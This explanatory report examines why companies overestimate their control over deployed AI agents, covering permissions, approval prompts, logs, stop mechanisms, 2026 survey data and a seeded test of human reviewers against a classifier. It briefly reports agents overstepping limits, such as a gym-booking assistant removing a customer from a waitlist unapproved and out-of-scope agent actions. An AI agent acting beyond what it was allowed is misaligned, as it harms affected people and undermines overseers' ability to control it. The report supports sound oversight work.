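# Why organizations overestimate their control over deployed AI agents

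## What control over an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. It works towards a goal over many steps, often with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. They also make claims about their control over these agents, for instance that a person approves anything serious or that staff can switch an agent off at any moment. Organizations often make such claims more confidently than the evidence from tests, logs and incidents warrants.

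Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step with a tool, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next round. They call the software that runs the loop the harness, and the additional software that connects the model to particular tools and services the scaffold. A company that rents its model from a developer can do little about the model itself, so it controls the agent mostly through the harness, which can hold an action back until a person approves it, and the scaffold, which determines what the agent can reach.

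AI agents often fail in mundane ways. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Claude found the speciality drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and lost money over the month. A later version, with better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but those results were poor evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

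### Who deploys an agent and who answers for it

Suppose an insurer buys an agent to handle small claims, or builds one on a rented model. It writes standing instructions, connects the agent to the claims database and the email system, and sets a trigger, such as the arrival of a new claim form. Much of the risk then depends on two settings. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can choose its route to the goal. An agent that can only read claims has a small action-space even if nobody watches it. One that can also pay them has a larger action-space, and the insurer has to decide whether a person approves every payment, approves only the large ones, or checks the records afterwards.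 Practitioners say there is a human in the loop when a person must review or approve the agent's work.

Many people share responsibility for controlling an agent. In IMDA's scheme, the board and executives decide what the company may use agents for and set limits on the data agents may see. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent. Security staff set baseline protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses, while employees who use the agent follow the usage policy and report faults. In IMDA's case study of a report-drafting agent at PwC Singapore, a use-case owner answers for appropriate use, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team maintains the guardrails, and subject specialists must check each draft before anyone relies on it.

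When an outside supplier provides the agent, the insurer remains accountable for what the agent does but may be unable to see what information it uses or how it stores data. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the model's maker, the system's builder and the firm that deploys it. There are also gaps within the company, where the executive who assures a regulator that an agent is under control is seldom the person who reads its logs or answers its requests for approval.

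### The ordinary controls

Control begins with an inventory, because a company cannot check an agent it does not know about, and agents are easy to forget. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for advanced AI, treats an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running even after the person who gave it has moved on. It proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose in that owner's words, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. Because a register can be wrong, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends periodically comparing it with the agents actually running and refusing access to any agent not on it.

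Permissions determine which data, tools and systems an agent can use. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The agencies' examples of breaking this rule include a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Permissions are technical barriers, which are stronger than written instructions. An agent told to leave the payroll records alone may do so nearly every time, but if the company withholds the login, protecting the records doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. IMDA advises companies to prefer technical barriers to written instructions.

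An approval prompt is a request for a person's permission before an agent takes its next action. Prompting for every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so companies reserve prompts for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. By default, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent and another of IMDA's cases, reads files without a prompt but needs approval to edit them or to run commands on the computer. Approval to edit lasts for the rest of the session, while approval to run a command is permanent for the project or the command. CodeBuddy prompts again if a later command resembles an approved one and looks suspicious. Whether a person reviews a risky action can therefore depend on what somebody approved weeks earlier and on how well software detects suspicious commands.

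Monitoring means watching agents as they act, by eye or with software that raises alarms. Logs are the records that remain afterwards. A log that an agent can alter is weak evidence of what it did, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to deny agents write access to logs. They also warn that an agent's tools may act outside the part of the system the company monitors, and that logs can grow so long and repetitive that staff struggle to find the important entries.

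Finally, an organization needs a way to stop the agent, such as a pause button, withdrawal of its credentials, or a rule that halts it automatically when it attempts something forbidden. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) wants authorised government staff to be able to pause or stop an agent if risks emerge. Stopping an agent is much less useful once it has completed the action. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that a pause button is also no help to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

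### Stated control, actual control and the gap between them

Oversight means knowing what an agent does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Control also includes barriers that work without anyone's attention. Stated control is how well an organization says, in policies, surveys or public statements, that it limits, watches and can stop its agents. Actual control is how well it does so according to independent tests and records. The control gap is stated control minus actual control, measured on the same quantity.

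That last condition is easy to break. Suppose a bank says its register covers 95% of its agents, but a search of its network shows that the register covers 80%. The control gap is 15 percentage points. Now suppose the bank compares the same 95% with a test showing that its reviewers catch half of all dangerous requests. Both figures may be correct, but subtracting one from the other is meaningless because they measure different things. The gap can also be negative, when an organization controls its agents better than it says.

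*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term, "oversight gap", with a different meaning. It defines the gap as the difference between how much oversight is needed when AI carries out AI research and how much that work gets. It treats both quantities as separate from oversight capacity, such as expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, because a company can have the capacity and not use it, whether to save money or through negligence.

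Oversight achieved is a large part of actual control, so the two gaps overlap, but the control gap is measured against what a company claims and the oversight gap against what it needs. A company that says it checks a tenth of its agents' code, and does, has no control gap but may have a large oversight gap. If a company claims to review every edit an agent makes to the canteen menu but reviews only half, it has a control gap of 50 percentage points that harms nobody. APRA, Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, had something close to an oversight gap in mind in April 2026, when it told firms to narrow the gap between the power of the technology they were using and their ability to monitor and control it.

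The control gap is the easier of the two to settle, because it can be found by comparing a claim with a test. This requires a claim specific enough to test, but no view on how much oversight is enough. That question depends on how one weighs safety against cost and speed, and Chan and colleagues avoid it by looking at changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level. Because the control gap also leaves that question open, a small gap does not prove safety.

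### Control as a chain

An organization can have every one of the ordinary controls and still stop few bad actions, because several of them work in sequence. The company must know of the agent. The agent's action must reach a check, which may be a person or a piece of monitoring software. The check must catch it, and the stop must come in time. So:

share of bad actions stopped = share of agents known × share of their risky actions that reach a check × chance that the check catches a bad one × chance that the stop comes in time

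In a hypothetical example, four links work 80%, 70%, 50% and 60% of the time. Each looks passable, but together they stop only about 17% of bad actions (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168). Even if reviewers never missed anything, the 0.5 would become 1 and the product would rise to 0.336, so about two thirds of bad actions would still get through. To stop 90%, four equally good links would each have to work about 97% of the time.

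The same arithmetic magnifies errors of judgement. In the table, also invented, a company overrates each link by 10 to 20 points.

| Link | Stated | Actual | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents known | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Risky actions that reach a check | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Bad actions that the check catches | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Stops that come in time | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All four multiplied | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

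No single error here is outrageous, but the company's figure for the whole is about two and a half times the true one.

Multiplying is legitimate only if each figure describes the cases that got through the link before it. This is the chain rule of probability. Write K for "the company knows the agent", R for "the action reaches a check", C for "the check catches it" and S for "the stop comes in time", and read the vertical bar as "given":

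P(K, R, C and S) = P(K) × P(R | K) × P(C | K, R) × P(S | K, R, C)

The links need not be independent of one another, but the figures must come from the right cases. A catch rate from a training exercise full of obvious faults does not belong in the formula, because the reviewers' real workload looks different. The share of agents that are known can stand in for the share of bad actions that come from known agents only if unknown agents go wrong about as often as known ones. If the unknown fifth of the agents produced half of the bad actions, the first figure would be 0.5 and the product 0.105. The estimate can also err in the other direction, since 0.7 is too low if approval rules pick out bad actions better than merely risky ones.

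Permissions mostly don't depend on the chain, because nobody has to review an action that the agent cannot take. If access limits blocked half of all attempted bad actions, and the four links worked as before on the other half, the company would prevent 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.168 = 0.584 of them, or about 58%. Without such limits, even perfect reviewers would raise the share prevented to only 34%.

### Mistaken claims, claims for show and outdated claims

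The size of a control gap does not show its cause. Sometimes the cause is a mistaken belief. For example, a head of security may sincerely think that reviewers catch most dangerous requests when they catch only half. Showing that person the results of a good test has a fair chance of changing the claim.

The test is less likely to change a claim made for show. A customer's questionnaire may have a box for human approval, so a company writes that a human approves all significant actions, though nobody involved relies on that being true. The test then has no belief to correct. The claim might change if a customer or regulator checks it and penalizes the company if it is false.

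A true claim about control can also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. Then an attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's access, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's identity. The company can still truthfully say that it has reviewed the agent's permissions, but the system has changed since that review.

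IMDA addresses this kind of decay by naming in advance the events that trigger a fresh review, such as a new model version, a change to a tool or a shift in the business around the agent. Putting an expiry date on the claim would serve a similar purpose. The categories can also overlap. If a manager learns that a review has lapsed but leaves the old assurance in the sales brochure, the outdated claim becomes one made for show.

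## What organizations say about their control over agents

Most of the evidence on how much control organizations say they have comes from surveys published in 2026 by consultancies, software companies and trade bodies. The surveys asked managers about policies, confidence and incidents, and many found high confidence alongside frequent incidents. Both the confidence and the incidents are self-reported, since a questionnaire doesn't involve inspecting agents or logs. Surveys can show what organizations claim, and sometimes that two claims are hard to reconcile, but they can't by themselves measure the difference between claimed and actual control.

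### Policies and how far they reach

In September, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at listed US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 98% said their companies had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorized agents in their own systems. About half of the companies using agents had not adapted their governance to them. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47% of respondents knew their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster.

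Since 98% of the sample had a policy and 26% had no means of detecting unauthorized agents, at least 24% had a policy but no means of detection. This is a weakness but not a contradiction, since a company can write a rule it can't enforce. These respondents weren't overestimating their control on this point, because they reported the problem themselves. If their companies tell customers that they know about every agent they run, they are making the claim for appearances. The survey is less informative about the other 74%, because nobody tested whether they could detect unauthorized agents.

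In a result that comes closer to a test, 92% of organizations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and Neely notes that the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells such reviews, and most reviewers find something, but the result still suggests that many deployments seemed better than they were until someone reviewed them.

In December EY and the research firm Oxford Economics published a larger survey, of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Yet 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% used real-time oversight for most or all agents. Agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of the organizations.

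The 6% is so low partly because an organization counts only if it has all three capabilities. If the capabilities were equally common and independent, each could exist at 39% of organizations and only 6% would have all three (0.39 × 0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 0.06). A manager asked only about the ability to stop an agent will sound much more in control than the same manager asked about all three.

Managers also criticize their controls when a survey prompts them to. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and 87% said their organization needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). People can say that and still be fairly confident in their existing controls, so the figure doesn't show that 87% lack confidence.

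### Confidence and practice in the same sample

The most quoted contradiction comes from a survey of 202 IT and security decision-makers, in which 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave new agents least-privilege access. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, ran the survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for software and AI agents. All respondents worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to TechInformed, 91% worked in technology functions and 71% at organizations headquartered in North America.

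SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) breaks both figures down. The 94% consists of 48.5% who were very confident and 45.5% who were somewhat confident. As for access, 38% of organizations gave agents broad standing permissions and reviewed them periodically, while 8% gave broad permissions and rarely or never reviewed them. Another 11% let agents inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed them, and 9% had no consistent process.

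The same people answered both questions, so if A% gave one answer and B% gave the other, at least A + B − 100% must have given both. Here 94% were confident and 67.3% did not use least privilege, so at least 61% were confident despite not using it. However, the 94% includes respondents who were only "somewhat confident", which is a low bar. At least 16% of all respondents were very confident without using least privilege (48.5 + 67.3 − 100 = 15.8), although the true figure could be as high as 48.5%.

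So for most respondents, confidence about access did not rest on least privilege. The survey answers don't show whether their agents actually had too much access. The confidence question covered all of an organization's agents, while the other covered only how new ones start out, and a diligent team might grant broad access at first and trim it at the next review. The 61-point difference between 94% and 33% is therefore not a control gap. Determining whether agents have too much access would require comparing the permissions each agent holds with the ones it uses.

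The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, reported similar figures in *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), based on an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility of agents, while 82% had discovered "shadow" agents, ones they had not known about, in the past year. At least half of the respondents must therefore have been confident and also have found an unknown agent, which is almost three quarters of the confident group.

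This conflict is weaker than it looks, because a company with good visibility should find unknown agents. One that scans its network every month will find more of them than one that never looks, and has better grounds for confidence. A company may also have found unknown agents first, then bought the scanner that now makes its staff confident. Repeated discoveries are harder to reconcile with confidence. The Paypers reports that 41% had found unknown agents several times, but the overlap between that group and the confident 68% could be as small as 9% of the sample.

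The same respondents were far less sure about retiring agents. Only 19% were highly confident that they fully retire agents they no longer need, and 21% had a formal process for doing so. The two groups may not be the same people, but the similar shares suggest that respondents can tell which controls they have and which they lack.

### Three different figures of 82%

The Cloud Security Alliance's 82% often appears alongside two other figures. AvePoint, which sells data management and governance software, commissioned Osterman Research to survey 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that more than four in five were very or extremely confident they could prevent unauthorized access to data. Security Buzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* gives the exact figure, 82.7%.

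The third comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs. It surveyed more than 900 executives and technical practitioners. According to Shadow AI Watch, 82% of the executives were confident that their policies could protect against misuse of agents, but technical teams were more sceptical.

| Survey | Who answered | What about 82% of them reported |
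|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | IT and security professionals | Discovering agents they had not known about |
| AvePoint | People responsible for data, security or AI programmes | Being very or extremely confident of preventing unauthorized data access |
| Gravitee | Executives only | Being confident that policies protect against misuse of agents |

Two of these figures are about confidence and the other is about a lack of knowledge, so swapping them can reverse a finding. Claw Times attributes Gravitee's 82% and its incident figure to VentureBeat, a technology publication. Gravitee's report also shares its title, *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, with a report from the security company NeuralTrust (Howroyd, 2026), which adds to the confusion. NeuralTrust's report is based on a survey of about 160 security chiefs.

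In Gravitee's survey, 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year. This can't be combined with the 82% figure for executive confidence to find how many confident executives worked at those firms, because the 82% leaves out technical staff and the overlap can be calculated only when the same people answer both questions. SidClaw's *88% of orgs had AI agent incidents* makes this mistake when it concludes that both figures describe the same organizations.

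### What counts as an incident

Reported incident rates run from 29% to 99%, and most of that spread comes from how much each survey counted.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | An agent acted out of scope, with measurable impact | 29% |
| EY, September | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| EMA | An agent acted out of scope, near misses included | 65% |
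| Cloud Security Alliance | An agent-related incident | 65% |
| Gravitee | An experienced or suspected security or privacy incident | 88% |
| AvePoint | At least one agent-related security incident | 88% |
| EY and Oxford Economics | A problem or near miss that required intervention | 99% |

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In EMA's survey, 36% of respondents reported a near miss that somebody caught before it did damage, and they make up more than half of the 65% that had seen an out-of-scope action. Catching a near miss shows that oversight worked, at least on that occasion. SecureWorld presents the 29% and the 36% as shares of the organizations that had seen an out-of-scope action, but they are shares of the whole sample, which is why they add up to 65%. EY and Oxford Economics did not assess severity, so their 99% could include minor errors, such as an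 agent filing a document in the wrong folder.

Counting suspected incidents can also make better oversight look worse, because an attentive security team will suspect more of them than a careless one. CIO Dive (2026) quotes Gravitee's wording, "experienced or suspected", but SidClaw's headline omits it. In March, EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reported that 45% of technology executives had a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data. CIO Dive ties those leaks to employees' unauthorized use of outside AI tools, which need not involve an agent.

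AvePoint's count covers unauthorized actions by agents, loss of control over them, improper data retention, and the creation of unauthorized AI identities. For generative AI in general, its list includes inaccurate content and the discovery of unapproved assistants, Security Buzz reports. AvePoint (2026) calls all of these "security breaches" in a press release, though few people would use that term for inaccurate content from a chatbot.

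The two surveys that asked about material or measurable harm give the lowest rates, 29% and 36%. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey is an exception. None of its respondents who had an incident said it had no material business impact, which puts its rate of harm at about 65%, more than twice EMA's 29%.

Size distorts these comparisons too, because a company with more agents has more chances of an incident. Suppose each agent has a probability p of causing an incident in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that a company with n agents has at least one is then

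1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company has 10 agents and each has a 5% chance of causing an incident, the chance that the company will report one is 40%. With 100 agents at 1% each, the chance is 63%, although each agent is five times safer. In EMA's sample, 43% of organizations ran between six and 20 agents and nearly 40% ran more than 20, so a yes-or-no question about incidents partly measures how many agents an organization has.

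Company size may also affect confidence. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted better approval, monitoring and control, compared with 70% of larger companies. If large companies are both more satisfied with their controls and more exposed to incidents, confidence will appear to cause incidents even where it doesn't, unless the survey results are adjusted for size.

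### Who paid for the surveys

Nearly every sponsor sells something that would close the gap its survey found. In *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026), Cequence's co-founder, Shreyans Mehta, says the company exists to close this gap. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questionnaire, though the Alliance did the analysis itself. Okta, which sells software for managing digital identities, ends its survey of security chiefs by recommending its own product for agents.

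A sponsor's interest influences which questions a survey asks and how the sponsor sums up the results, though it doesn't make the answers false. The headline of Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* counts the very confident and the somewhat confident together. EMA's report also states that 47% of organizations cannot reliably inventory their agents. The breakdown in SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* shows that this includes 18% that keep an inventory by hand, and that only 28% said their visibility was partial. A manual list may well be out of date, but a company with eight agents could manage with one.

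Sponsors can benefit from reporting high confidence, which makes the incidents look more shocking, but low confidence can also help them sell products. In 2026, Okta published one report in which executives appear overconfident about AI and another in which security chiefs doubt that they can control agents. A reader of either might decide to buy identity software. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict, and no simple correction will remove it.

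### Whether confidence carries any information

AvePoint's survey is a better test than the others because it compares confidence with incidents of the same kind. AvePoint asked respondents how confident they were of preventing unauthorized access to data, and whether AI-related unauthorized access had occurred in the past 12 months. Such an incident had been experienced by 72% of those who were very confident and 62% of those who were extremely confident.

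Extremely confident organizations reported fewer incidents than very confident ones, contrary to AvePoint's suggestion that confidence may be a sign of risk. About 379 respondents were very confident and about 241 were extremely confident. If these are treated as random samples, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference is just under 8 points. The true difference would then be between about 2 and 18 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

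An organization's confidence seems to be only a weak indicator of whether it has had a known incident. Of the extremely confident organizations, 38% went a year without one, compared with 28% of the very confident organizations. A customer who took extreme confidence to mean that no known incident had occurred would be wrong 62% of the time.

Even this modest link has other possible explanations. An incident may have lowered a respondent's confidence from extreme to high, in which case confidence reflects past incidents and doesn't predict future ones. Extremely confident organizations may also look less hard for incidents and so miss more of them. AvePoint's key findings also give no incident rate for the remaining 17%, who were less than very confident. If 90% of them had an incident, confidence would be a fairly useful signal, but if only 50% did, AvePoint's warning would have some basis.

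AvePoint also points out that confidence rose from 75.5% in 2025 to 82.7% in 2026, while the share of organizations with a generative AI incident rose from 75.1% to 89.5%. Respondents estimated that agents took part in 39% of work processes at the time of the survey, up from 27% a year earlier. With agents in wider use, controls could have improved for each use of AI even as more organizations had at least one incident.

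Other surveys find that organizations reporting better controls also report better results. The EY and Oxford Economics survey compared organizations that had seen an agent act incorrectly. Of those with the full set of capabilities, 77% said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. Only 6% of organizations had the full set, so the 77% is based on at most about 105 organizations. These organizations were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval (54% compared with 33%), which may have offset some of their gain in control. The same people rated the controls and reported the results, which would produce some agreement even if neither answer were accurate.

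In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), half of the companies that rated their governance "advanced" could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% overall. But Okta's description of "advanced" includes automated, real-time access controls, so companies that can revoke access quickly are more likely to choose that rating.

### Who is confident and who is not

Okta's survey is also the best evidence that overconfidence is not universal. In the survey, 306 chief information security officers and other senior security executives agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I know where my agents are". Only 47% were confident they could identify all the agents in their environment. Slightly fewer thought they could centrally control what agents access (46%) or authorize what individual agents do (45%), and fewer than 30% strongly agreed.

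Okta also reports that German security chiefs were the most confident about oversight, although 58% of them placed their own organization in the two lowest of four maturity levels. This is weak evidence of overconfidence because Germany supplied only 8.5% of the sample, or about 26 people, so the 58% represents about 15 people.

Several other surveys found little confidence in control over agents. Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, an identity software company, surveyed 235 security leaders, and 95% doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of agents, according to Dataconomy. The data security company Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and only 23% claimed full visibility of their agents. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* notes that Rubrik thought even that figure was probably too high. In a Deloitte survey, only 21% of organizations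 claimed mature governance for agents. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* interprets this as a sign that governance has fallen behind.

Wording accounts for part of the gap between these results and EMA's 94%, since "full visibility" and "all agents" set a higher standard than being somewhat confident. The respondent's job may also matter. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of executives were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools, while 52% of employees admitted using such tools without approval. The executives were nearly twice as likely to be confident as the security chiefs in Okta's other survey, but they were asked about AI tools in general, which are probably easier to see than agents. Hospital surveys ask staff of different ranks the same questions, so differences between ranks are easier to interpret.

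EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) found that chief executives were more concerned about AI risks than other top executives were, which suggests that confidence does not simply rise with seniority. Top executives as a group were on average half as worried as consumers about whether companies follow responsible AI principles, and only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. However, a chief executive can worry about AI in general while trusting the company's own safeguards.

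Unusually for a survey, one from later in 2025 tested what executives knew (EY, 2025). On average, the 975 respondents' organizations had put in place seven of nine measures for responsible AI, but only 12% of the executives correctly matched AI risks with controls. Even among chief risk officers, only 11% did. The test covered AI in general, and choosing the right control in a questionnaire is different from running one. But it did check answers against something other than the respondents' own opinions. A survey of agent oversight could go further by asking for a figure that an inspector can verify, such as the share of agents on the register.

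## How well people check what agents do

A company can truthfully report that a person approved every action its agents took, even if nobody examined most of those actions. An approval log shows that somebody accepted each request, but not whether they read it, understood it or would have refused a dangerous one. The log therefore contains almost no information about how often the company's checks stop bad actions.

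Suppose a bank's agents make 10,000 requests in a month and 10 of them are dangerous. Staff who approve everything unread would log 10,000 approvals, while staff who read everything and refuse only the dangerous requests would log 9,990. The approval rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, and in both cases the bank can say that a person decided on every request.

Many developers admit to approving agents' requests without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, so at least 27% did both. The share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for requests to use the internet or outside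 tools.

Developers who closely reviewed their agents' code were not much more careful about checking the agents' actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a company that reviews all its agents' code may still have examined few of their actions. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

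Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They made this adjustment because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The percentages may not hold for developers in general, because the respondents were volunteers and the researchers discarded almost two thirds of the submissions. The answers are also self-reported, though people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

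### Why attention falls when a system is usually right

Psychologists studied automation complacency, often in aviation, long before AI agents existed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring the tendency, describes a complacent person as someone who monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and misses failures or responds too late as a result. Both experts and novices do this.

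Complacency depends heavily on what else the person has to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who produced the first experimental evidence of it, found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People who supervise agents usually have such competing tasks, because they use agents to free up time for other work.

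Reliable automation makes people worse at catching its failures. In one experiment that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Rare faults are also hard to spot because attention fades, regardless of trust. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* summarizes research showing that people get worse at noticing infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch, and cannot keep up efficient attention for hours.

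A better agent can do less harm even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its dangerous requests. Suppose the share of requests that are dangerous falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 10% because such requests have become rare. The number of dangerous requests that get through then falls from 40 to 9 in every 10,000 requests. The company is safer, but if it still says that its reviewers catch 60% of dangerous requests, it now has a control gap of 50 percentage points where it had none.

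People can also trust automation too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that they often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect system, perhaps because they expect flawless performance and give errors too much weight. A reviewer who has just seen an agent delete the wrong folder may check everything for a while. Reviewers are more likely to become complacent after a long run of harmless requests.

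### One dangerous prompt among many

The largest direct test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, handles most approvals instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

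Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved. This was a seeded test, which places a known fault or dangerous request in normal work to see whether the check catches it.

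Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that ran a command only if both the testers and the classifier allowed it would have stopped 943 commands, six more than with the classifier alone. The testers also did little to make up for the classifier's mistakes. They caught only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

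Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits the research on vigilance. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than changes in their attention.

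Because there were so many testers, the 95% margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points. Whether the figure applies to ordinary work is much less certain. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command wiped it. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product, and "clearly dangerous" commands are easier for a classifier to catch, as they are for a person, so the 89% may overstate how well auto mode works. Even if the testers caught three times as many such commands in their own jobs, they would still miss more than half.

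*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured a much higher catch rate under different conditions. In that experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked about 60% of these seven, taking about eight seconds per decision.

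In Yan's experiment two in five actions were out of bounds, whereas each of Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan also described every action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money, while Anthropic's testers had to read shell commands, which is much harder. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show how much rarity alone affects what people catch. The results do show that there is no single human catch rate that a company could apply to its own staff.

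Yan's participants also rated how much control they had. One group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly telling the agent to ask, and then decided the cases that came back to them. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. All the groups reported a high level of control, with no reliable difference between them, so a manager would have learned almost nothing about how much these people stopped by asking whether they felt in control.

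### What users approve and what they never see

Anthropic's August article also reports that, in real use, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but a high approval rate alone can't show carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, perfect reviewers could approve 99.9% of all requests.

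Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do push back on some things. But comparing this with how often they reject individual commands is less informative than it looks. People can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way, but they seldom have a reason to refuse a harmless command, such as one that lists the files in a folder.

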